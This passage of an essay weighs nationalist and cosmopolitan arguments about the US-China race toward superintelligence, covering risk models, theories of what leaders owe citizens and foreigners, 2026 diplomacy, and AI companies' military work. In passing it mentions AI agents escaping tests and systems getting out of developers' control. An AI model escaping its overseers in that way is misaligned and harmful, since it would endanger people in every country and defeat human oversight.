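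The model's answer depends heavily on the 15% risk from racing. Roussel and colleagues derive this figure from surveys that asked AI researchers about the overall chance of very bad outcomes, not about how much racing adds to it. Yet in the model, all of that risk comes from racing and none from a country that pauses. If a paused project still carried a 10% risk, pausing would be much less attractive. The pause in the model is also temporary, so the countries still get the benefits of superintelligence later. A permanent ban would be harder to justify by self-interest.

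Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplify by treating each country as a single rational person who decides once, although an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. They think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, but that it will grow as governments come to fear losing control. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Dung co-wrote it, and two of the other authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. So the three arguments from self-interest aren't wholly independent.

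Together, they give nationalists good reasons to fear a race, but none of them measures how much danger racing adds, which a nationalist still needs to know.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also claim that their case against self-interested racing undermines the moral case for racing. Under the formula, this follows if compatriots gain at least as much as foreigners do, because any added risk that is too high for a nationalist is then also too high for a cosmopolitan. If foreigners would gain more, a cosmopolitan might accept a risk that a nationalist would reject. For example, someone who thinks that an American lead would free billions of people from the threat of tyranny could consider the race bad for Americans but good for the world.

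### The reply that a lead buys time for safety

Many people who want an American lead in AI agree that superintelligence is dangerous, and give this as a reason for wanting the lead. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. In their 2026 book, he and Tantum Collins argue that democracies can't afford to lose this contest but that how they win may matter most of all, according to Penguin Random House's *The Bitter Struggle*. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety.

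A country that is a year ahead of its rival can spend six months testing its AI and still be six months ahead, while a country that is level with its rival would fall behind. In the formula, the claim is that seeking a lead makes *q* negative because it lowers the risk of catastrophe. A cosmopolitan who believed this would have a strong reason to support seeking the lead, unless it harmed foreigners in other ways. So if she disagrees with Buchanan, the reason may have nothing to do with how much compatriots count.

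In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead makes the leading country more cautious but its rival less so, which supports half of his argument. In one case, the loser gets nothing, ability mostly decides who wins, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader will then pause even against a racing rival if losing control is at least about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. For evenly matched countries, that threshold is 8.9. The country that is behind will race against a paused leader unless losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times for evenly matched countries.

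It also matters how a country gets its lead. If it gets ahead by cutting corners, it adds risk first and may not make up for it later. Suppose haste adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would remove three. The lead reduces the risk only if the government spends most of that year on safety. If it stops after four months and removes one point, everyone is in more danger than if it hadn't sought the lead.

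A country can also get ahead by slowing its rival down, which doesn't require rushing its own AI development. This is one attraction of export controls on chips. Transformer cites a report that traces the American controls of October 2022 to several people, including Buchanan. The controls could backfire, though, if they persuaded China that it was in a race and had to catch up whatever the risks.

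Leads in AI may also be too short to provide much time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for a brief advantage makes no sense. The figures predate the current generation of AI, and a 2% difference in scores doesn't show how many months behind a country is. But the figures are a reason not to plan on a lead that lasts for years.

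ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* summarises one theme of a late-2025 interview with Buchanan by saying that leadership in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety". That time runs out unless the U.S. also builds more power plants, enforces its controls and uses AI in government.

Another problem is that America's lead over China doesn't give any American company a lead over its domestic competitors. If OpenAI spends six months on safety, Anthropic might overtake it, and vice versa. The companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the American government would have to make them. The closer they came to superintelligence, the more they would seem to lose with each month of waiting. A government that promises to use its lead for safety could make that promise more believable by announcing in advance how much of the lead it will give up and which test results would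 make it stop development.

### What both sides want

Nationalists and cosmopolitans can share several priorities even if they disagree about the race.

- **Preventing loss of control.** An AI system that escapes its developers could harm people in every country, including the one that built it. Both sides have reason to want tests before a company trains or releases a stronger system, and the power to stop if it fails them.
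- **Securing models.** A nationalist doesn't want a rival to steal her country's AI, and a cosmopolitan doesn't want a thief to remove its safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a scale with five levels of security, on which only the highest can stop a determined attack by a powerful government. They put the leading companies at level two or three.
- **Reporting incidents.** If a Chinese company learns why an American company's agents escaped from a test, it can look for the same fault in its own. A prompt report could also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.
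- **Keeping weapons from terrorists.** A terrorist with an AI-designed virus would threaten Shanghai as well as Chicago, so the two governments could share ways to detect and block such misuse.
- **Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons.** Rendall and his co-authors worry that a government that is falling behind may let AI decide when to launch. People everywhere would be safer if none did.
- **Checking compliance.** Both sides want agreements that governments can verify. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide as long as it needed enormous data centres, though they note that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller ones.

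Raimondo (2026), a former U.S. commerce secretary, combines nationalist and cosmopolitan aims in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*. She wants the United States to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks.

A nationalist can coherently want a rival's AI to be safe without wanting to strengthen the rival's military, but acting on both aims is difficult because the same information often affects both. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre isn't training superintelligence might also learn how the army uses it. A method for making AI follow instructions more reliably could prevent an accident and also improve a rival's weapons. A nationalist will therefore want to share less than a cosmopolitan, even when both want the rival's AI to be safe. They should find it easiest to agree on sharing information that helps prevent accidents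 but gives little military advantage, such as a description of how an AI agent got out of a test.

### Where they part

Chip export controls divide nationalists and cosmopolitans when they help compatriots by hurting people abroad. Suppose a ban on chip sales benefits each of 340 million Americans by 2 units and harms each of 1.4 billion Chinese people by 1 unit. A cosmopolitan should oppose the ban because the total harm (1.4 billion units) exceeds the total benefit (0.68 billion), but anyone who values Americans' welfare more than about 2.1 times as much as Chinese people's should support it. If the ban also made a worldwide catastrophe less likely, the cosmopolitan might support it too. So she needs evidence that the ban improves safety, while many nationalists would be satisfied with evidence that it keeps America ahead.

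Nationalists disagree among themselves about export controls, because China can retaliate. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, written for the American think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen report that China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths, and AI hardware needs such minerals. Lonergan and Jensen want less punitive trade policies for America's own sake.

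On benefit sharing, a cosmopolitan thinks a Malawian's need for an AI-designed drug gives America a reason to supply it. A nationalist may want to know what America gets in return, such as minerals or support for its safety rules. But Americans would give up so little by sharing some benefits that a moderate nationalist should support it anyway. Suppose each American gave up 0.02 of her gain from AI and this gave each foreigner 0.01, perhaps because companies shared drug formulas that others could use cheaply. Foreigners would gain nearly 12 times as much in total as Americans lost. Even someone who counted an American's gains and losses 10 times as much as a foreigner's should accept this trade.

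A cosmopolitan will also accept more added risk if the benefits are shared, as in the first table. A government that wanted her support for a faster programme could therefore try offering a binding promise to share. A vague hope that the benefits will spread wouldn't be enough, because she would be accepting the danger now, and a later government could keep the benefits at home.

People divide less predictably over whether to accept parity, meaning a rough balance between the leading powers. Lonergan and Jensen argue that, under a strategy of restraint, a gap between America and a rival matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security, and they think nuclear deterrence keeps the country safe. A nationalist could accept parity on those grounds if she wants a lead only for protection, but not if she wants her country to be first for its own sake. According to an article from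 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, it mattered greatly who developed nuclear weapons first in the Second World War, but it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. If AI is more like the Cold War case, second place may be tolerable.

A cosmopolitan might welcome parity because it would stop one country from dominating the others, or fear it because evenly matched rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners. A nationalist who accepts parity may not support stricter safety rules. Lonergan and Jensen, for example, still want America to strive for leadership in AI, and they recommend looser regulation at home so that American companies can grow.

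Nationalists and cosmopolitans disagree most about harms that fall mainly abroad. The formula so far applies to a catastrophe that would harm everyone equally. Suppose instead that it would harm each American only a tenth as much as each foreigner, perhaps because AI-designed crop diseases would cause famine in poor countries but only higher prices in America. If foreigners gain nothing from the race, the highest risk a cosmopolitan would accept hardly changes, at 0.25%. The limit rises to 2.4% for someone who gives Americans a weight of 10, and to 60% for someone who counts only Americans.

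The self-interested case against racing therefore works best when AI threatens everyone together. It gives a country little reason to avoid harming outsiders whose suffering would barely affect it. A moderate patriot may still refuse to impose such a risk because outsiders have rights, but she would then be giving something up for their sake, which a purely self-interested government has no reason to do.

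## What national leaders owe their citizens and everyone else

A president who accepts a loss to avoid endangering people abroad gives up something that belongs to millions of others, who chose him to look after it, whereas a private person who does the same gives up something of her own. Many diplomats and philosophers therefore think officials have duties that private citizens lack.

### The official as trustee

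A trustee manages property for another person's benefit. Ana may give $100,000 of her own to a malaria charity, but she may not give away $100,000 she is looking after for her orphaned nephew, even though the charity would do just as much good with it. In 1689, John Locke described political power as a trust that the people can take back from rulers who betray it. On this view, a finance minister may not send a tenth of the budget abroad merely because she thinks it is right, although any citizen could send a tenth of his own income.

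Being a trustee limits what Ana may do with her nephew's money but gives her no new rights against anyone else. She can't steal from the neighbours to increase his fund, because he has no right to steal from them either. Similarly, if no American may endanger Peruvians for her own advantage, it is hard to see how 340 million Americans could authorise a president to do it for them. Anyone who thinks leaders have a wider permission must explain where it comes from.

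George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, defended a fairly wide freedom for leaders to favor their own citizens. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) describes government as "an agent, not a principal". It has to serve the interests of the society it represents, whatever the moral impulses of some of that society's members, much as a lawyer has to serve her client. Those interests are military security, the integrity of political life and the people's well-being. Kennan thinks they are neither good nor bad, because every state has them simply by being a state, and that a government needs no moral justification for pursuing them.

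But he holds that a government escapes moral criticism only if it defines its security reasonably, which means accepting that security is never complete and that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. The "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump called for in his AI Action Plan would probably not meet this condition, since a rival could hardly feel secure under it.

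In 1985 Kennan also put two dangers ahead of national rivalry, a major war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. His first argument appeals only to the national interest. Short of nuclear war, he says, the worst the Soviet Union could do to America would be a far smaller tragedy than either danger. His second argument is moral and, he concedes, perhaps religious. He sees an element of sacrilege in staking the planet on "the comforts, the fears and the national rivalries of a single generation". If he had thought superintelligence equally dangerous, he would presumably have put preventing an AI catastrophe ahead of beating China.

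His comparison with lawyers doesn't support his argument well enough. A lawyer may fight hard for a guilty client partly because the court also has a prosecutor, a judge and rules against bribing witnesses. World politics has no such judge, and the people a government endangers often have nobody to argue for them.

### Buchanan on serving only one's own people

Allen Buchanan's *In the national interest* (2005) examines the claim that foreign policy ought always to serve the national interest alone, except where a decision doesn't affect it. He calls this the Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis. Hans Morgenthau, an influential theorist of international relations, had called the national interest "the one guiding star" in foreign policy. A weaker claim, the Permissible Exclusivity Thesis, is that a state may always act on the national interest alone. Buchanan attacks the weaker claim because if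 leaders aren't permitted to ignore everyone else, they can't be obliged to.

A blog post, *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan* (2007), describes two defences of the weaker claim and Buchanan's replies. The first, fiduciary realism, combines the idea of a trust with a picture of the world in which no global authority enforces rules, states are roughly equal in power, and each cares mainly about its own survival. On this view, the rational policy is to subjugate others before they subjugate you, and moral rules don't apply.

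Buchanan replies that states cooperate on many things, such as cultural exchange and peaceful technology. He also points out that the thesis would let a rich, safe country put any small extra gain for itself ahead of a great improvement in the lives of the world's poorest people.

If AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage, the bleak picture may be becoming true of America and China, but only of those two. Malawi can't subjugate America, so fear of subjugation gives an American president no reason to ignore Malawians. And a duty to ensure the nation's survival doesn't imply a duty to seize every further advantage.

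According to the second defence, the national interest isn't the highest value, but the world goes better if leaders act as though it were, much as sellers in a market serve their customers by seeking a profit. In Morgenthau's version, societies have incompatible moralities, so a state that acted on its own morality would try to impose it on others. Buchanan replies that most moral systems aim at peaceful coexistence, and that human rights law can restrain moral crusaders as well as selfish governments. The comparison with markets is especially weak for an AI race, where countries that each put their own citizens first can leave all of those citizens worse off, as Parfit described.

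Buchanan would still let governments put their own people first in many matters, as part of a division of labour that respects everyone's human rights. The blog post objects that he gives little reason to accept human rights, even though some governments flagrantly ignore them. A leader could avoid Buchanan's conclusion by rejecting human rights altogether, but a leader who invokes them against China cannot consistently do that.

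### Whether an office can permit a wrong

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum considers Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and later beheaded him. Applbaum has Sanson defend himself as a modern professional might, by arguing that others decide who dies and that he performs executions rather than killings. But a new description of an act doesn't make the old one false, so Sanson still kills people when he executes them, and some of them are innocent.

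Applbaum concludes that a role can't ordinarily permit what would otherwise be wrong. The practice to which the role belongs must have good reasons behind it that the people it harms could accept. A boxer may punch his opponent because the opponent agreed to fight, but a boxing licence alone wouldn't permit him to punch a spectator. A president who skips safety tests in the name of strategic competition exposes Peruvians to danger. On Applbaum's view, he needs reasons that Peruvians could accept for a system in which each leader takes such risks for his own nation.

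Michael Walzer thinks a leader may sometimes have to do wrong. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a politician whose police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within a day, so the politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes torture is wrong. Walzer thinks the politician may have done what a politician ought to do and still be guilty of a moral crime. A good politician would know he was guilty, and ideally he would face some penalty.

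The politician in Walzer's example knows what a bomb does to an apartment building, but a leader who likewise says she had to endanger Peruvians to save her country is guessing what a rival would do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. If her gamble succeeds, she could at least submit to an inquiry and compensate the people she endangered, but nobody will be left to hold her responsible if it kills everyone.

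Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) permits overriding the rights of innocent people only when the danger is both horrifying and imminent. He thinks Britain could defend bombing German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close, but not after that danger had passed. A leader who cites Walzer to justify overriding those rights therefore needs more than a general worry that China might pull ahead in AI within ten years.

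### Trustees of humanity

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2011) argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* that governments are trustees for humanity at large as well as for their own citizens, and so must consider the outsiders their policies affect, even if no treaty requires it. In a 2013 article with the same main title, he compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thinks sovereignty is now more like owning a flat in a crowded high-rise, where owners can paint their walls any colour but must consider the people upstairs before storing petrol in the kitchen.

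Governments have often used appeals to humanity to excuse colonial rule. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti replies that his own appeal gives foreigners a voice in decisions that affect them, without authorising anyone to intervene in another country. He also expects officials to make better decisions if they have to hear from those people and answer to them. Before loosening its rules on testing advanced AI, for example, the American government could publish its risk assessment and take comments from Peru.

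The theory has some support in international law. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his rejection of a purely domestic view of governments' responsibilities. But advisory opinions don't bind states, and this one wasn't about AI.

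A government with a duty to hear outsiders and consider their interests may still decide against them. Under Benvenisti's theory, a president may not ignore Peruvians, but the theory doesn't specify how much weight their interests should get. It probably does the most good where a government could protect foreigners with little sacrifice and simply hasn't thought about them.

### "The Strategist's Dilemma"

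In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a RAND paper, Cibralic (2026) applies Nagel's distinction to American AI strategy. National leaders have agent-relative obligations to protect their own citizens. Because AI could change the world so much, they also have agent-neutral obligations to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. Nagel thought that both kinds of reason make legitimate demands and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them.

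Cibralic thinks catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should make national trade-offs only among those. She argues against treating leaders' obligations to their citizens and to everyone else as a single balance. A leader could instead weigh everything on one scale, as the formula for an acceptable level of risk does.

Suppose a crash programme adds a 2% risk of catastrophe and is worth 100 to the leader's citizens. A steady programme adds 0.1% and is worth 60, and a pause adds nothing and is worth 20. If the limit on added risk is 0.5%, the leader must reject the crash programme and may then choose the steady one for her citizens' sake. She would have to reject the crash programme even if it were worth 1,000. If she instead weighed risk and benefit on a single scale, a large enough benefit to her citizens could justify any risk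 short of certain catastrophe.

This approach lets a leader favor her own citizens in ordinary policy but not gamble with everyone's future. It also handles the symmetry problem well, because an American president can want the Chinese government to follow the same rule.

The main difficulty is deciding how likely a catastrophe must be to count. If every conceivable catastrophe counts, the leader must reject every strategy, since even a pause might give a reckless rival time to cause one. If she sets a limit of 0.5%, she must accept a risk of 0.49% but reject one of 0.51%. She could also approve ten separate programmes that each add a 0.4% risk and together create a risk of about 4%.

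The limit should therefore apply to the total risk over some period, such as a decade. Even then, two countries that each used up their allowance would roughly double the danger to the world. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so officials who want a programme will be tempted to estimate its risk at just under the limit, which is a reason to have outsiders make the estimate. These problems don't refute Cibralic, since speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary and still save lives. But a rule that excludes catastrophic risk gives little guidance until someone chooses a number and specifies what it covers.

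A harder problem arises if restraint could also lead to catastrophe. Suppose a leader thinks racing would leave the world with a 2% risk of catastrophe. If she pauses, a careless rival will go ahead alone and create a 3% risk. A rule that limits the risk to 0.5% forbids both options and gives her no basis for choosing between them.

If she counts only the catastrophes that her own programme would cause, she should pause. That fits the common view that killing is worse than failing to save, but it fits badly with an obligation to *prevent* grave harm to anyone, which also covers people the rival's AI would kill. It seems better to choose the option with the lowest total risk, which here means racing. But if each leader believes that the other side is the careless one, both will race because each thinks it is safer.

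So a leader in this position should first look for other options. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe one in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This would partly involve making its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If such measures cut the risk of pausing from 3% to 1%, the leader would no longer have a safety argument for racing.

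### A leader's gamble

Suppose an American president believes that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will dominate the world. Racing would prevent this but add a 1% risk of human extinction. That risk amounts to about 83 million expected deaths, about 80 million of them foreign.

For an American who thinks only of herself, the race is worth the risk if Chinese dominance would be more than a twentieth as bad as death, that is, if she would accept a 5% chance of dying to avoid the certainty of living under it. Americans would probably disagree widely about whether they would.

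Most of these theories of office predate the AI race, so their verdicts are inferences.

| View | Should the president race? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the national interest counts | Yes, if dominance would be more than a twentieth as bad for Americans as death | Only effects on Americans |
| Kennan | Probably not | Reason to think Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction |
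| Applbaum | Not unless the people he endangers could accept his reasons | Good evidence that they would be worse off if China won |
| Walzer | Not yet, and he would be guilty even if he had to | Proof that a horrifying defeat is imminent |
| Benvenisti | Not before hearing outsiders and weighing their interests | The strength of their objections |
| Cibralic | No, if the limit is below 1% | Counting Chinese dominance as a catastrophe too |

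If permanent dictatorship, the last entry, counts as a catastrophe, a 20% chance of it exceeds any sensible limit, and holding back is impermissible too. Defenders of racing will want to count it, and they may be right for some kinds of dictatorship. But Cibralic's limit protects everyone, so they would also need to argue that the claim to better values holds for people in other countries, such as Brazilians and Indians.

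The president might answer that voters chose him to beat China. People may risk their own lives, as mountaineers do, or authorise a surgeon to risk them. Governments also impose deadly risks on citizens who haven't individually agreed, as when they conscript soldiers to resist an invasion. So an elected leader's mandate can cover some gambles with citizens' lives.

Winning an ordinary election probably does not give a leader consent to take this risk. Voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues, and someone who voted for American leadership in AI may never have heard that it carried a 1% risk of killing her children. On Kennan's own comparison, a lawyer whose client is offered five years in prison can't reject the offer and risk a life sentence without asking the client. A leader who wants to rely on consent would have to publish his estimate of the danger and put the choice to the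 public, or at least to the legislature. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a gamble with every citizen's life seems to need at least as much approval.

Even then, a majority would be risking the lives of children and of people who voted against it. Voters can usually correct a bad decision by removing the leader who made it, but not if the decision causes extinction. An American vote also can't give consent on behalf of people in Peru.

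### What leaders said and did in 2026

The American statements of September 2026 come close to the view that only the national interest counts. Trump remarked that whoever wins AI wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Elgan, 2026, *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*). Taken literally, Bessent's claim would justify almost any risk to stay in front. Elgan objects that Chinese developers quickly copy American advances, so an American rush would speed China up too.

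Bessent doesn't seem to have meant it literally, since he also promoted talks with China. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel at the White House that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange to take place by November. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

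In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences over AI. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Kennan could have endorsed this, because it protects Americans and requires no special concern for anyone else. Trump was less willing to accept limits. In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

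The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In a speech the same day, Trump called AI almost entirely positive, said its bad aspects needed great care, and rejected any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle it. A trustee for Americans could reject a particular global rule because it would do them more harm than good. Rejecting all such rules in advance is harder to defend, even on national grounds, because some might protect Americans from an AI accident in China.

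Bessent later said, more specifically, that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

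Both leaders can therefore claim to be acting for humanity without having given up much so far. Xi's language is closer to Benvenisti's, but coordination between two powers gives other countries no voice. American chip policy shows why they might want one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Officials may have good security reasons for the rule, but on Benvenisti's view they should still have considered how it would affect a Brazilian university that needs the chips.

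Cibralic's approach requires leaders to specify how much catastrophic risk they would refuse to run, and none of these statements does so. The dialogue might help them do this if the two sides compared their methods of testing models, but it is unclear whether they held the formal exchange they had promised for November. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

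Military contacts have meanwhile expanded. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in early December that Washington wanted "strategic stability" and did not want to strangle China, but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* had named the G20 summit in Miami as the expected venue.

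## AI companies between humanity and the nation

Unlike Trump, the heads of AI companies were not elected to look after a nation's interests. Several of these companies have promised in writing to benefit all of humanity. They have also offered their AI to the American armed forces, and some of them argue that this is a way of keeping the promise.

### Promises to humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early model for such promises in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to his common good principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should do so purely for everyone's good and be guided by moral ideals that people hold in common. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, explains that he wanted people to commit early because it is easier to agree to share while nobody knows who would gain most. The psychologist Joshua Greene, quoted by the Future of Life Institute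 (2018), similarly said that some company or nation will have advanced AI first, so people should agree beforehand that "this is not a private good".

That reasoning was stronger in 2014 than it is now. The leading companies know they are ahead, so they have less to gain from promising to share. It therefore matters more whether they keep their earlier promises.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also made the unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The commitment doesn't mention nationality, so it would apply to a Chinese project that met these conditions.

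OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission several times. Fortune (2026) found that its filings for 2016 and 2017 included the aims of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the mission in a filing released in November 2025 no longer included the word "safely". In OpenAI's *Our structure*, the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, repeated this mission in *Our principles* in April 2026 and promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change (Altman, 2026). But he mentioned neither the Charter's fiduciary duty nor its commitment to assist a rival. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so the company hasn't clearly withdrawn either promise.

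Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has to balance its shareholders' interests with a public purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The company used to describe its purpose as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

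None of these missions names a country, but none requires cosmopolitan impartiality either. An AI system that gave each American $10,000 and everyone else $10 would still benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's early wording about spreading benefits evenly would have ruled that out, but its current mission doesn't.

### The turn to national security

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned military use of its models. It then dropped the general ban but kept a rule against using them to develop weapons or hurt people. That December it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

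Meta likewise used to forbid military use of its Llama models, which anyone could download. In November 2024 it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, and it later extended the exception to American allies. Big Think cited the change as evidence that companies were building AI to serve "under national flags". But people who download a model can ignore its licence, so the exception probably showed Meta's allegiance more than it affected which armies could use Llama.

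After employees wrote a letter protesting a Pentagon drone project, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped this promise in February 2025. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development. Google's revised principles still refer to international law and human rights, but they no longer rule out whole categories of product. In December 2025, the Pentagon began offering Google's Gemini to its staff on an internal AI platform.

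Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, in June 2025. In September it stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it doesn't sell its models, even if the companies themselves are based elsewhere. A Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore could therefore lose access, whatever it was using Claude for.

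### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

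OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could have kept the limits the government had just punished Anthropic for demanding. OpenAI seems to have accepted different wording. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI considers its limits stronger than Anthropic's because its models run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved. That could be true, but outsiders can't check it because the work is classified.

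Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, a federal judge in California called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under a separate law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to mean that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

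Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The government urged it to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it had nearly finished doing so for classified work. But the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). At the start of December, Anthropic opened its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted American public-sector teams on a government cloud (unwire.hk, 2026, *Anthropic Claude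 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*).

Someone defending humanity against the nation could have taken Anthropic's position, but so could a patriot who cared about nobody abroad. The limit on surveillance protects Americans, and Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough. After its victory in August, Anthropic said it wanted to work with the government "so all Americans benefit from this technology", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Its supporters gave both kinds of reason. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that a former CIA director, other former officials and Catholic theologians urged the court to rehear the case, on the grounds that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI and fits Catholic teaching.

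### What Chinese companies owe their state

Anthropic defended its ban on Chinese-owned customers by pointing out that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law. So a Chinese company that sincerely wants to benefit everyone could still have to help its government spy on foreign users. Chinese rules from 2023 also require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

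American companies have legal duties to their state too. American surveillance law lets the government compel them to help collect foreigners' communications. A Brazilian who uses an American chatbot therefore has some of the same reasons to worry as one who uses a Chinese chatbot. The main difference is that an American company can resist in public. Anthropic refused a demand from the defence secretary, sued him and won in one court, and its executives kept their freedom and wealth. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company challenging the People's Liberation Army in this way.

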